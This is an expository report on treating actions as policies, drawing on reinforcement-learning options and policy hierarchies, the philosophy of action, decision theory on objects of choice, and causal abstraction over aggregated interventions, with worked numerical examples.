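# Actions as policies: hierarchical decision-making and the mechanisms that carry actions out

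## Background: three senses in which an action is a policy

When a person decides to open a door, they choose only the general action. A lower-level process works out the arm movements one after another, adjusting to the weight of the door and to whether the latch gives. In reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how agents learn from rewards, a *policy* is a rule that gives, for each situation, what to do next or the probability of each option. On this view, the chosen action, opening the door, is itself a policy. A *mechanism*, such as a motor routine, a subprogram or a subordinate agent, turns the choice into effects.

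Decision theorists and philosophers of action study the same layering in other terms, and "an action is a policy" means something different in each field.

### Markov decision processes

The usual mathematical setting for policies is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, describe it as an agent interacting with an environment in discrete time steps. At each step, the agent perceives the state of the environment and picks a primitive action, one that the model does not break down further. The environment then returns a numerical reward and moves to a new state. The new state may be random, but its probabilities depend only on the current state and the action.

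Which actions count as primitive depends on the model. Sutton and colleagues give muscle twitches and joint torques as examples. A model of a delivery firm could equally treat a drive to the depot as primitive, and would then not include steering.

A policy in an MDP assigns a probability to each available primitive action in each state. Unlike a fixed sequence of moves, it covers every state the agent might reach.

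To compare policies one needs a way of adding up rewards that arrive at different times. The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. With γ at 0.9, a reward that comes ten steps later than another counts for about 35 per cent as much. The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of all future rewards, discounted in this way, if the agent starts in that state and follows the policy. Nobody has to add up the whole future to find it, because the value of a state depends in a simple way on the value of the state that follows:

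$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma\, V^{\pi}(s') \,\right]$$

Here *s* is the present state, π the policy, *r* the reward from the next step and *s′* the state in which that step ends. E is the average over the randomness in the environment and, if the policy is random, in the policy too. An optimal policy gives every state the highest value any policy could give it. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, notes that every MDP has at least one optimal policy.

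An action in this model lasts exactly one step. Sutton and colleagues object that the model therefore doesn't include courses of action that last for a variable time. Their example is a traveller considering a journey to a distant city. She weighs the trip against its expense, then decides whether to fly or drive, then whether to take a taxi. Calling the taxi involves finding a telephone, lifting the receiver and dialling. If muscle contractions are the only actions in the model, the journey exists only as a pattern across an enormous number of steps. The traveller compares journeys, so a model of her decision ought to include them.

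### A door and a detour

A much smaller case has the same feature. An agent wants to reach the next room, and being there is worth 10. Each step brings a reward of −1, and the discount factor is 0.9. A stiff door leads straight into the room. Each push takes one step and opens the door with probability *p*, regardless of how many pushes have failed before. A successful push puts the agent in the room at the end of that step, and a failed one leaves it where it was. The agent can also take a detour, which always reaches the room in exactly two steps. Once the agent starts either course, it continues until it reaches the room.

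The value formula applies directly to an agent that is halfway through the detour. It has one step left, which is certain to succeed, so the value of its position is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. The −1 is not discounted because it occurs during the step, while the 10 is discounted because it comes at the end of the step. The value is less simple to calculate for an agent that plans to push the door, because it may end up in the room or stay where it is, in front of the shut door.

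This agent chooses between taking the detour and pushing until the door opens, and neither is a primitive action. The detour is two moves in a fixed order. Pushing follows a rule, which is to continue while the door stays shut, and this may take one step or twenty.

### Doing one thing by doing another

Philosophers approached layered action differently, through the word "by". A person lights a room by flicking a switch, and flicks the switch by moving a finger. The relation runs only one way, since nobody flicks a switch by lighting a room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Action* gives the two cases that have shaped the discussion. In Donald Davidson's case, a man who flips a switch turns on the light and also unknowingly alerts a burglar. In Elizabeth Anscombe's, a man works a pump by moving his arms up and down, sends poisoned water to a house by working the pump, and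 poisons the people inside by sending the water.

Davidson and Anscombe held that the man at the pump performs one action, which fits several descriptions. Alvin Goldman counted a separate action for each distinct property, so pumping, pumping at noon and pumping while smiling are three actions. That seems too many. But the one-action view is also awkward, because it treats moving his hands and poisoning people as the same action, even though the man surely moved his hands before he poisoned anybody.

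Davidson adopted Anscombe's point that a person can act intentionally under one description and not under another. For a theory of choice, this matters more than how many actions the person performed. The man at the switch meant to turn on the light but did not mean to alert the burglar. So an account of what someone chose has to use a description that fits the choice, and such a description will usually leave out much of what happened.

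The word "by" also covers non-causal relations. Bennett, in *An Analysis of the ‘by’-locution*, faults an earlier account for missing cases like "He divorced her by signing a document". The signature counts as a divorce under the law, but it doesn't cause one in the way that a switch causes a light to come on. This report uses "mechanism" only for the causal cases.

Even there the relation has two halves, which an MDP treats differently. Suppose flicking the switch is a primitive action. The transition probabilities then include the chance that a flick lights the room. The finger movement by which the person flicks the switch lies below the primitive action, and the MDP doesn't represent it. Layered models add this lower half. Philosophers still dispute whether the chain has to end in "basic" actions, which an agent does directly rather than by doing something else.

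### Time, realisation and delegation

Calling an action a policy can mean three things. It may mean that the action unfolds over time and responds to events along the way. It may mean that the action can be carried out in several lower-level ways, called its *realisations*, and that choosing the action leaves open which one occurs. Or it may mean that the agent delegates the action to something that itself makes choices.

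Researchers in reinforcement learning have worked out the claim about time in most detail. Sutton and colleagues extended the MDP with options, which are lower-level policies with rules for where they may start and when they stop. One example is an option for opening a door, whose policy covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it. They describe options as "closed-loop", meaning that they use feedback, and this is the part of the claim that matters. An instruction to push exactly three times also takes time to carry out, but an agent following it would keep pushing a door that had opened on the first try, and would stop after the third push even if the door was still shut.

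Philosophers came to responsiveness through a problem with defining action by its causes. Davidson had proposed that an action is a bodily movement that the agent's desires and beliefs cause and make sense of. He then imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, yet he did not let the man go intentionally. Some philosophers reply that the movement was not sensitive to circumstances in the right way. Had the rope been stickier, the climber would not have adjusted his hands to release it. Harry Frankfurt argued that the missing element is guidance, which has to continue throughout the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no agreed solution, so the example gives some reason to think that responsiveness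 is part of action but does not show that it is what makes a movement an action.

The claim about realisations belongs mainly to decision theory. Decision theorists often call the things an agent chooses between its "options", but that word has a different meaning in reinforcement learning, so "alternatives" is safer. In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) asks what these alternatives are and starts from two standard answers. Leonard Savage treated an alternative as a function that gives an outcome for each way the world might be. Such a function somewhat resembles a policy, except that it gives outcomes rather than actions and does not by itself specify steps or feedback. Richard Jeffrey treated an alternative as a proposition that the agent makes true, such as that she eats a berry from this bush. That proposition is true whichever berry she picks and whichever hand she uses.

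Schwarz discusses Jeffrey's example of an experienced marksman who adjusts his posture to the wind and to the quality of his rifle. According to Schwarz, the direction in which the marksman points the rifle is part of what he chooses, because his goals and his information give him reasons to point it that way. Schwarz therefore rejects the view that the marksman merely chooses to aim at the target while some process beneath his awareness sets the torques in his joints. If Schwarz is right, one cannot find the boundary between choice and mechanism by asking what the agent consciously had in mind.

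Jeffrey also suggested that a choice may assign probabilities to several acts instead of settling on one, as a policy in an MDP can. But while an MDP agent's next action is sampled from the policy's probabilities, Jeffrey's probabilities express how confident the agent is about what it will end up doing, given that a berry may turn out to be of another kind or a muscle may fail.

Delegation requires more than layers of control. The *Hierarchical Control* section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* describes a delivery robot whose top layer holds a list of places to visit. The top layer passes the coordinates of the next place to a middle layer, with a limit of 200 steps. The middle layer steers towards the target, turns left whenever a whisker sensor touches an obstacle, and reports whether the robot has arrived. The top layer has no information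 about the obstacles. This robot illustrates the claims about time and realisations well, because the top layer leaves the route open and the route depends on what the whisker hits. But the middle layer only applies a short steering rule, so it can hardly be said to choose anything.

The case is stronger for other systems. In feudal reinforcement learning, which Klissarov and colleagues trace to work by Dayan and Hinton in 1993, a "manager" sets subgoals for "workers" and rewards them for reaching those subgoals, so each worker has its own reward to maximise. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit considers larger systems, such as corporations and their departments, where agents make up a bigger agent. His working test is whether it is useful to think of both layers as agents whose behaviour can be predicted from their beliefs and goals. People may well disagree about whether a given system passes.

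The door example shows that one claim can hold without the others, since as it stands it supports only the claim about time. "Push until the door opens" responds to the door, but a push is primitive, so the choice leaves nothing open about how to push. If the model included a hand and a shoulder, and a motor routine selected between them, the claim about realisations would hold too. Delegation would require something like a porter who is told to get the door open and has his own view of how much strain his back can take. A delegated action always leaves something open, because otherwise the porter would have nothing to choose. But an action that leaves something open need not be delegated, because habit or a coin toss can settle the rest. A choice can also leave something open without extending over time, as when someone decides to flick a switch and does not care which finger they use.

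No single theory covers all of this. Reinforcement learning alone has several formalisms for layered action. Klissarov and colleagues use options as their common language and think the underlying ideas are closely aligned, though they grant that some researchers may feel misrepresented. Schwarz wants to know how to describe an agent's alternatives given what the agent is unsure of, and a theory of how policies start and stop does not solve that problem. Kulveit writes that, as far as he knows, there is not yet a good mathematical formalism for agents made of agents.

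## One chosen act, many ways of carrying it out

An agent that leaves the details of an action open still needs a description of each action to compare it with others. Schwarz uses an example to show why it is difficult to choose the right description. A walker finds a shrub one Sunday and wonders whether to try a berry. It is a blueberry, but for all she knows it may be a poisonous tutsan berry. If she eats it, she eats a berry, eats a blueberry and eats something on a Sunday. Schwarz counts these as one act under several descriptions, and the walker could use any of them when deciding whether to eat the berry.

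### Savage's functions and Jeffrey's propositions

Decision theory ranks alternatives by expected utility, the average value of their possible outcomes weighted by probability. Savage defines an act as a function from states to outcomes, so any uncertainty is about the state rather than the act. Eating the berry leads to a pleasant taste if it is a blueberry and to poisoning if it is a tutsan berry, and the walker is unsure only which of these states she is in.

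One of Savage's examples shows how much such a function leaves out. A cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be bad. He can break it into the bowl, throw it away, or break it into a saucer to inspect it first. Using the saucer is a small policy, since what the cook does next depends on what he sees. Savage's function records only the results: a six-egg omelette if the egg is good, a five-egg omelette if it is bad, and a saucer to wash in both cases. One needs the policy to work out the function but can't recover the policy from it. Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, objects that these functions also leave no room for chance once the state is specified. F. J. Anscombe and R. J. Aumann allow for chance by letting the functions return probabilities of outcomes.

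Jeffrey, whose alternatives are propositions that the agent makes true, treated states and outcomes as propositions too. The expected utility of an alternative *X* is

$$EU(X) = \sum_{O} U(O)\, Cr(O \mid X)$$

where *U(O)* is the value of outcome *O* and *Cr(O | X)* is the agent's credence, or degree of belief, in *O* on the assumption that *X* is true. (Whether agents can have credences about their own acts while they are still choosing is a separate dispute.)

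The result depends heavily on the wording of *X*. Suppose the walker thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the berry is a tutsan berry, and that eating a blueberry has a utility of 10 for her and being poisoned has a utility of −100. The proposition that she eats a berry from the shrub then has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100 = −23, so she should walk on. The proposition that she eats a blueberry has an expected utility of 10, because nobody gets tutsan poisoning from a blueberry. If the berry is in fact a blueberry, eating it would make both propositions true, but the second contains information that she doesn't have.

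A description of an act can also contain too little detail. Schwarz imagines someone who will be rewarded for closing her eyes unintentionally and punished for closing them intentionally. She decides to keep them open. If her eyes do close, it will most likely be by accident, so the bare proposition that she closes her eyes has a high expected utility. But that utility comes from closing them by accident, which she can't choose to do, and she would be punished for closing them on purpose.

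### Conditions that pull apart

To find the right level of detail, Schwarz sets out conditions that a list of alternatives should meet. They rest on a modest sense of "can", in which an agent can do something if some decision it would have made with different beliefs or desires would bring that thing about. A hiker at a fork can go either way, because her direction depends on what she believes and wants, but someone who has fallen out of a helicopter has no choice about reaching the ground.

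- *Ability*: the agent can make every alternative true. Otherwise the theory might advise the hiker to lift off into the sky.
- *Cover*: for anything the agent can make true, there is an alternative whose choice would make it true. A list that contained only "turn left" would fail.
- *Maximality*: no alternative follows from another. If "raise the left hand" is on the list, "raise a hand" is not.
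- *Deliberational Certainty*: the agent could rationally become certain of the alternative merely by deciding on it.

Schwarz presents Ability, Cover and Maximality as attractive but does not prove them. Deliberational Certainty has more support, since standard Bayesian models of choice treat an agent who has decided on something as certain of it. It also gives the right result for the walker, who cannot make herself certain that she will eat a blueberry just by deciding to. A weaker rule, requiring only that she be certain she *can* make the alternative true, would be inadequate. Suppose she knows that one of two berries in front of her is a blueberry and the other a tutsan berry, but not which is which. She can be certain that one of her possible decisions would lead to her eating the blueberry, but that doesn't help her choose.

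She could not become certain that she will eat a berry from the shrub, because her arm might go numb on the way to her mouth, and she would be foolish to bet her life that it won't. Deliberational Certainty therefore favours descriptions that commit her to less and less. Cover and Maximality have the opposite effect, because they require a separate alternative for each act she could perform.

Jeffrey's marksman has such fine control over how he holds the rifle that he in effect selects among thousands of combinations of torque in his joints, and Cover requires an alternative for each one. He might be nearly certain of "Shoot at the target", but that description fits thousands of those combinations equally well. A description in exact angles would distinguish them, but he doesn't know the angles. No list of ordinary descriptions seems to satisfy all the conditions together.

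The list would be shorter if the marksman chose only to aim, but Schwarz rejects that view. His appeal to the marksman's goals and information seems right for the difference between pointing at the target and pointing away from it, but less convincing for the last fraction of a degree. The final adjustment makes sense given those goals and that information, but a motor routine can also serve a person's goals and use information about the wind, so the adjustment need not have been part of the man's choice of target. Schwarz grants that the marksman doesn't control every aspect of his movements, and insists only that his control is much finer than "aim at the target". The example doesn't settle how much finer, which an account of layered action would need to do.

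### Trying and deciding

Several decision theorists, including Sobel, Joyce and Hedden, took an agent's alternatives to be trying, intending or deciding to do something, rather than outward acts. Schwarz explains the appeal with an example. Nobody can raise their arms while paralysed, so if "I raise my arms" is an alternative and I would hate to be paralysed, raising them has a high expected utility simply because it excludes paralysis. But a dislike of paralysis is no reason to raise one's arms. "I decide to raise my arms" avoids this problem because it is compatible with being paralysed.

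Pollock reached the same point through what he calls action omnipotence, the assumption that agents always succeed in doing what they choose. In his example, he would rather see a film than stay at home with a book, but he can only get to the cinema by bus, and there is an even chance of a bus strike. The expected value of going to the film averages over what happens if he goes, so it leaves out the chance of a strike, even though that chance matters to the choice. Practical decision analysts avoid this problem by comparing *trying* to go with staying at home.

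Evaluating attempts works well in another of his cases. You will get 10 dollars if you wiggle your left index finger in ten minutes, or 100 if you wiggle the right one, which is paralysed now but may have recovered by then. If *p* is the chance that the right finger will move when you try, trying to move it is worth 100*p* dollars, which is better than wiggling the left one when *p* is above 0.1.

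But people can't always try. In Pollock's example, he throws a wooden block into an incinerator and then tells you to paint it red. Nothing you could do would count as trying. You couldn't try even if he had only tricked you into thinking the block had burned, so the obstacle is your belief. You can also lose the ability to try between deciding and acting, because every decision comes at least a moment before the action. Success is guaranteed only if it is certain both that the agent will be able to try and that trying will work. Pollock finds no act that meets this standard.

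Treating options as decisions rather than overt acts also causes problems. Pollock's wife might be angry if he decided to run for Congress but excited once he was running, so the consequences of the decision are a poor guide to whether he should run. People also decide to go to the shops and then never go. Schwarz adds that decisions need descriptions just as much as overt acts do, so the same problem arises for the marksman. "He decides to hit the target" is too coarse. But if he could decide on an exact set of torques, and somebody offered a prize for adopting that set, he would be irrational if he failed to win it, which is absurd.

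An agent's decisions may not always be within its power either. A demon might watch the hiker's brain and strike her down as soon as she is about to decide to turn left. Hedden answers that people can decide to do anything they don't believe they would fail to do, which would make the ability to decide depend only on facts internal to the agent. As Schwarz points out, Hedden concedes that the demon's victim lacks this ability and holds that decision theory does not apply to such cases. Schwarz is also inclined to exclude them, but they show that the ability to decide depends on facts outside the agent.

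Pollock's own solution keeps ordinary acts as the alternatives and changes the way of scoring them:

$$\text{expected utility}(A) = P(\text{can try } A)\,\big[\,EV(\text{try } A) - EV(\text{nil} \mid \text{can try } A)\,\big]$$

Here *EV* is expected value in the ordinary sense, and *nil* means doing none of the things under consideration. The formula subtracts the expected value of *nil* because some good things would have come anyway. In Pollock's illustration, you get 10 dollars whatever you do. Act *A* would bring another 10, but you have only an even chance of being able to try it. Act *B* would bring one more dollar, and you can certainly do it. Without the subtraction, *A* scores 0.5 × 20 = 10 and *B* scores 11, which wrongly favours *B*. With it, *A* scores 0.5 × (20 − 10) = 5 and *B* scores 11 − 10 = 1.

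The value of *nil* has to be conditional on the agent being able to try the act, since being able to try may itself be good news. Suppose *A* is the pointless act of turning a twenty-dollar bill round in your hand, and you will have such a bill only if you win a lottery. Trying *A* then goes along with being 20 dollars richer. The value of *nil* also includes those 20 dollars, so the formula correctly gives *A* a score of zero.

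Pollock then proves that ranking acts by this formula is the same as ranking policies of the form "try *A* if you can try *A*, and otherwise do nothing" by their ordinary expected value. In the 10-dollar case, the policy for *A* is worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 15 and the policy for *B* is worth 11, so the gap is 4, as before. Pollock set out only to deal with failure, but ends up treating the choice of an act as the adoption of a policy. The policy is very simple, since it distinguishes just two situations and calls for action in only one.

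It also doesn't specify how the agent tries. Pollock describes trying as carrying out a plan, which may be explicit, taken from memory or built into a skill such as riding a bicycle. He adds that there is no natural limit to the ways of performing a given type of act. Most people flip a light switch themselves, but one could train a dog to rub against it. The value of trying must therefore be an average over all the plans the agent might use, and Pollock's formula treats the weights in this average as given.

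### Probabilities and virtual propositions

Jeffrey had addressed the weights more directly in 1968, when he suggested that a choice may assign probabilities to several acts. According to Schwarz, Jeffrey modelled this on his account of learning, in which a glance at a cloudy sky makes someone more confident about the weather but not certain of anything.

The proposal fits the fact that choices are gambles, but it doesn't explain where the probabilities come from. Schwarz asks how a robot would find them. The robot has a motor command that normally moves it left, but a glass wall would stop it and a slippery floor might. At first its alternative could be "move left with probability 0.8, stay put with probability 0.2". If it learns that the floor is probably wet, these might become 0.5 and 0.5. To work out such probabilities, the robot needs a model of what the command does in each kind of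 circumstance. A programmer could instead install a fixed rule for the probability of moving, such as the probability of a clear path and a dry floor plus half the probability of a clear path and a wet one. But a robot with only this rule could not correct the "half" if it found that it slipped nine times in ten on wet floors.

In his own answer, Schwarz assumes that whenever an agent chooses, its beliefs and desires put it into a control state. For the robot this is a motor command, and for a person it is whatever state starts the action. The agent's probability function contains a label for each control state, such as *X\** for the state *X*. The label doesn't describe anything, not even a movement or a pattern of nerve signals, and Schwarz calls such labels "virtual" propositions. They are the alternatives the agent chooses between. Conditional probabilities connect them to the world,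 such as a probability of 0.9 for moving left given *X\**, and the agent learns these by choosing *X\** and observing what follows.

This resolves most of the conflict. Every control state has its own label, so Cover holds however many control states the marksman needs. Maximality holds because no label follows from another. An agent can be certain of a label just by choosing it, since that certainty rules out no way the world might be. The agent can also recover Jeffrey's probabilities from *X\** and its current information. Ability can still fail, because the demon can block a control state without removing its label. Schwarz responds by restricting decision theory to agents with full control over their decisions. He admits that this may also exclude agents who merely suspect there is a demon, and such agents surely do have something to decide. For everyday advice, he thinks "eat a berry"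 is usually specific enough, because the walker hardly cares which hand she uses.

Schwarz himself mentions a more serious gap for layered action. Classical decision theory has a single point at which beliefs and desires turn into action, but a hierarchy of control systems seems to be at work when people move their limbs. As an idealisation, he treats this hierarchy as a mechanism that selects the final motor commands. That fits a little awkwardly with his marksman example, where he refused to leave the torques to a process beneath the choice. If a mechanism does select the commands, then the probability of an outcome given *X\** is again an average over realisations, and we need to specify the weights.

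### Manipulations without a definite effect

Statisticians and philosophers who study causes met the same problem when reasoning about experiments. They usually assume that the effects of setting a variable to some value do not depend on how one sets it. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, show how this assumption fails for a variable defined as a function of others. Their example is total cholesterol, which combines LDL, which promotes heart disease, with HDL, which protects against it. In their hypothetical population, 20 per cent of people have high HDL and 40 per cent have high LDL, independently of each other, which gives the following shares.

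| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of people | Chance of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 8% | 0.3 |

If a doctor sets a person's total cholesterol to medium, the person's chance of heart disease becomes 0.1 if this is done with high HDL and 0.8 if it is done with high LDL. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous. One can honestly give the whole range, assign probabilities to the two routes, or say that one can't tell. A randomised trial of treatments for total cholesterol would instead produce a single figure, and nothing in the results would show that the figure depended on which drug the doctors had used.

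A simpler invented case shows how far the mix of routes matters. Suppose that several drugs raise total cholesterol by the same amount. Those that work through LDL raise the risk of heart disease by 4 percentage points, and those that work through HDL lower it by 2. Let *q* be the share of cases in which the rise comes through LDL. The average effect of raising total cholesterol is then

$$4q - 2(1-q) = 6q - 2$$

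which is zero when *q* is 1/3. A trial in which half the patients took LDL-raising drugs would report that raising cholesterol adds 1 point of risk. If only a fifth of them took such drugs, the trial would report that it removes 0.8 of a point. Neither trial need contain a mistake.

The effect must lie between −2 and +4 if each drug moves only one component, but it can fall outside that range if a drug moves both. *Lost in Aggregation* (Tsao, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) studies linear models, where the effect of raising a total by one unit is the sum of each component's effect times the amount that component moves. A drug that raised LDL by two units and lowered HDL by one would still raise the total by one, and in the invented case it would add 10 points of risk.

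*Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* (Caetano, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same arithmetic can make the effect of an aggregate come out negative even when every component has a positive effect. Its example is the time children spend on enrichment activities such as homework, music lessons and sport. If an hour of homework were worth 4 points on some measure of skill and an hour of sport 1 point, a child who replaced an hour of homework with two hours of sport would spend an hour more on enrichment and lose 2 points. In the paper's data, some estimates of the effect of an extra hour gave at least 30 to 40 per cent of the weight to comparisons in which one activity falls while the total rises. Estimates that left those comparisons out were roughly twice as large.

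Tsao and colleagues conclude that any causal claim about an aggregate, such as a year of schooling or a thousand calories, assumes some distribution over its components, even if nobody has stated it. By the same reasoning, if a chosen act can be carried out in several ways with different effects, any causal claim about the act assumes some distribution over those ways.

### When the realisation makes no difference

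Sometimes one can forget about realisations altogether. The theory of causal abstraction, which Rubenstein and colleagues developed in 2017 and Beckers and Halpern in 2019, sets out when. It compares a detailed model of some system with a simpler one, using a map τ that translates detailed values into coarse ones. In the cholesterol case τ would turn a pair of HDL and LDL levels into a total. The simple model counts as an abstraction if intervening and translating can happen in either order:

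$$\tau\big(\mathcal{M}_L[x]\big) = \mathcal{M}_H[\tau(x)]$$

The left-hand side is the result of carrying out the intervention *x* in the detailed model, described coarsely. The right-hand side is the simple model's prediction from a coarse description of the intervention. If τ translates two detailed interventions into the same coarse one, the right-hand side is the same for both, so the left-hand side has to be the same too. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, call this requirement the abstract invariance condition: two detailed values may share a coarse description only if their further effects, described coarsely, are the same. The earlier definitions are not well defined without it.

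Whether the condition holds depends on which effects the model includes. Spirtes and Scheines also consider a version of their example in which the chance of heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, and is 0.3 at the medium level by either route. A model of total cholesterol and heart disease then doesn't need to include the routes. But in their example high HDL also causes another disease, which has a chance of 0.9 with high HDL and 0.2 with low HDL. If the model includes that disease, the route matters again. Likewise, someone who wants a door open may not care which hand opens it, but the choice of hand matters if they also care about a sprained wrist.

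The condition is stricter than a decision-maker needs, because it must hold for every setting of the background factors, not just on average. If two roads to the airport are each closed one day in ten, but never on the same day, they violate the condition. A traveller with no traffic news can still treat "drive to the airport" as a single act, because the roads are equally good to her. Xia and Bareinboim cite their earlier work from 2024, which requires only that the two models agree on the probabilities relevant to a particular question.

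One can also make the condition hold simply by declaring that the awkward realisations don't count, for example by saying that nobody has really set total cholesterol to medium unless they did it through LDL. That may be a reasonable refinement if one states it beforehand. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) shows what goes wrong if one states it afterwards. In its opening dialogue, a researcher predicts the result of an intervention. When a colleague carries it out and gets a different result, she tells him that he must have done something other than what she asked. He keeps trying until the result matches, and she declares her prediction confirmed. If only the actions that fit a model's predictions count as its interventions, every model that fits the passive observations passes every experiment. The paper proves that no way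 of matching real actions to interventions can avoid this circularity and also satisfy a set of desirable-looking properties. In practice, protocols and conventions fix which actions count. An agent learning what its own acts do needs a similar standard, one that includes the attempts that went badly.

### A fixed mix or a policy

If the realisations differ in ways that matter, the chosen act needs a weight for each one, and the simplest approach is to fix the weights in advance. *Formalizing and falsifying causal pathways of rare events*, a 2026 paper on tracing the causes of unusual events, draws the detailed value from its usual distribution among cases that fit the coarse description. In the cholesterol table, 32 of every 44 people with a medium total have high LDL, so under this rule setting the total to medium gives a 0.61 chance of heart disease. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics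 on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) describes tests that, for each coarse intervention, sample from the detailed settings that τ maps to it. If the sampler picked the two medium profiles equally often, the chance would be 0.45. The rate in the whole population is about 0.48, so setting total cholesterol to medium looks harmful under the first weighting and slightly protective under the second.

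Xia and Bareinboim let the weights depend on the circumstances. In their example two companies sell insurance plans of three kinds.

Two of the plans are cheap. One of them pays out on a claim with probability 0.9, the same as the expensive plan, and the other with probability 0.1. A cheap plan sold by the more reputable company is the better one with probability 0.8, compared with 0.2 at its rival. So "buy a cheap plan" leads to a successful claim with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 at the reputable company and 0.26 at the other.

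A fixed half-and-half mix would give 0.5 at both. If half of all customers use each company, that figure is the correct average but is wrong for every customer. Suppose a buyer would pay for the expensive plan if it raised her chance of a successful claim by more than 0.5. The plan raises her chance by 0.16 at the reputable company and by 0.64 at the rival, so she should buy it only from the rival. With the fixed mix, the gain appears to be 0.4 at both companies, so she never buys it. Weights that vary with the company already amount to a policy in the reinforcement-learning sense.

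Tsao and colleagues object to weights of this kind. They require an intervention on a total to disconnect its components from their usual causes, because otherwise one may mistake a correlation due to a shared cause for a causal effect. If "setting" total cholesterol only meant observing people whose total happened to be medium, a hidden illness that altered both cholesterol and the heart could make harmless cholesterol look dangerous. This is a good objection to relying on observation, but it has less force against acting in a way that depends on circumstances. In the insurance example, each plan still contributes its own causal effect, and if all the plans paid out equally often, the choice of company would make no difference. But buying a cheap plan no longer has a single number for its effect, so one can't assume that a figure from one company's customers applies to the other's. Tsao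 and colleagues also allow that some sensible interventions may leave part of the usual influences in place.

When a skilled mechanism carries out an action, modelling the action as a fixed mix of ways to do it can be wrong even on average. Suppose the wind is equally likely to blow from the left or the right, and the marksman hits the target only if he aims into the wind. He always does this, so he always hits. Someone who recorded only his aim would see him aim left half the time and right half the time. If they modelled "shoot at the target" as a random draw between the two, they would predict a hit on only half his shots.

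The size of this error has a simple form. Let *v*₁ and *v*₂ be the values of two realisations, which may vary with the circumstances, and let *q* now be the probability that the mechanism uses the first one in the circumstances at hand. The true expected value exceeds the one computed from the average of *q* by

$$\mathrm{Cov}(q,\; v_1 - v_2)$$

This is the covariance, which is positive when the mechanism tends to use a realisation where that realisation works better. For the marksman it is 0.5. In the insurance example it is zero because the good cheap plan is better by the same amount at both companies, so the fixed mix gave the correct average there.

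A fixed distribution over realisations is enough if the mix is unrelated to anything the agent knows when it chooses and to how well each realisation would work. Habit or a coin toss may meet both conditions. A competent mechanism will usually violate the second, because its competence lies mostly in adjusting to circumstances.

Savage and Jeffrey can still describe the marksman's choice correctly. Savage's function would map both winds to a hit, and Jeffrey would assign hitting a probability of 1. But both descriptions summarize what the policy achieves under present conditions. If the marksman's shoulder stiffens so that he can no longer turn to the left, we can work out from the policy and the odds of the wind that his chance of hitting has dropped to one half, which we couldn't work out from the old probability. And if the wind can change while he is aiming, the policy also has to cover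 what he does from moment to moment and when he stops, as options in reinforcement learning do.

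## Policies whose actions are policies

To predict how the marksman's shot will turn out, one has to know how he adjusts his aim to the wind. Reinforcement learning represents such adjustments by specifying the lower-level policy in full. One can then calculate from that policy and the environment's transition probabilities how the action tends to end and how much reward it brings on the way, without assigning weights to its realisations by hand. This lets an agent compare extended actions much as it compares primitive ones, and higher-level policies can choose among them.

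### Policy hierarchies

Bui, Venkatesh and West (2002), in *Policy Recognition in the Abstract Hidden Markov Model*, define such a stack of policies exactly. They wanted a computer to watch people through surveillance cameras and work out what they were doing at several levels of detail, so they needed a model of how a plan turns into movements. Their building block is a *local policy*, which has four parts:

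- the states in which it applies;
- the probability of each action in each of those states;
- the destination states, in which it may stop;
- the probability that it stops on reaching each destination, which has to be 1 if the policy doesn't apply there.

An *abstract policy* has the same four parts but selects other policies instead of primitive actions. A policy hierarchy with *K* levels above the primitive actions is then a sequence of sets

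$$\mathcal{H} = (\Pi_0, \Pi_1, \dots, \Pi_K)$$

where Π₀ contains the primitive actions and each later set Πₖ contains abstract policies over the policies in Πₖ₋₁. A primitive action counts as a policy that always stops after one step, which gives the definition a bottom.

Suppose someone wants to sit down in the next room. Level 0 contains the primitive actions, which are single pushes and single steps. Level 1 contains "push until the door opens", "take the detour" and "walk to the chair". Level 2 contains "go and sit down", which picks pushing or the detour while the person is outside and walking to the chair once they are inside. The current level-1 policy selects the primitive actions until it stops. Only then can the level-2 policy stop too, and if it doesn't, it picks another level-1 policy for the state the person has reached.

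The definition doesn't let a policy skip levels, so "go and sit down" can't select a single push directly. This hardly matters, because we can add a level-1 policy that pushes once and stops.

The definition doesn't give the lower levels aims of their own. Bui and colleagues leave out rewards because they want to track people's behaviour whether or not it is good. A policy hierarchy therefore covers actions that unfold over time and choices that leave the details to a lower level, but it doesn't yet cover delegation to something that chooses for its own reasons.

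### Options

Sutton and colleagues arrived at nearly the same building block from the side of planning and learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still describes their options as the most widely used formalism for actions that extend over time. An option is a triple

$$o = \langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle$$

where *I*, the initiation set, contains the states in which the option may start, π is the policy that selects actions while the option runs, and β gives the probability that the option stops in each state it reaches. In the option for opening a door, *I* contains only states in which there is a door, and β detects that the door is open. Sutton and colleagues also describe a controller that docks a robot with its battery charger. It may start only when the charger is in sight, and it stops when the robot has docked or has lost sight of the charger. Its designer never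 has to decide what the robot should do elsewhere.

An option of this kind can't be made to stop after exactly twenty pushes, because β depends only on the current state and the agent faces the same shut door after the twentieth push as after the first. Sutton and colleagues therefore also allow *semi-Markov* options, whose actions and stopping may depend on everything that has happened since the option started, but on nothing before that. Klissarov and colleagues mention a simpler substitute, an option that stops with probability 1/20 after every step. It runs for twenty steps on average and doesn't need to count them.

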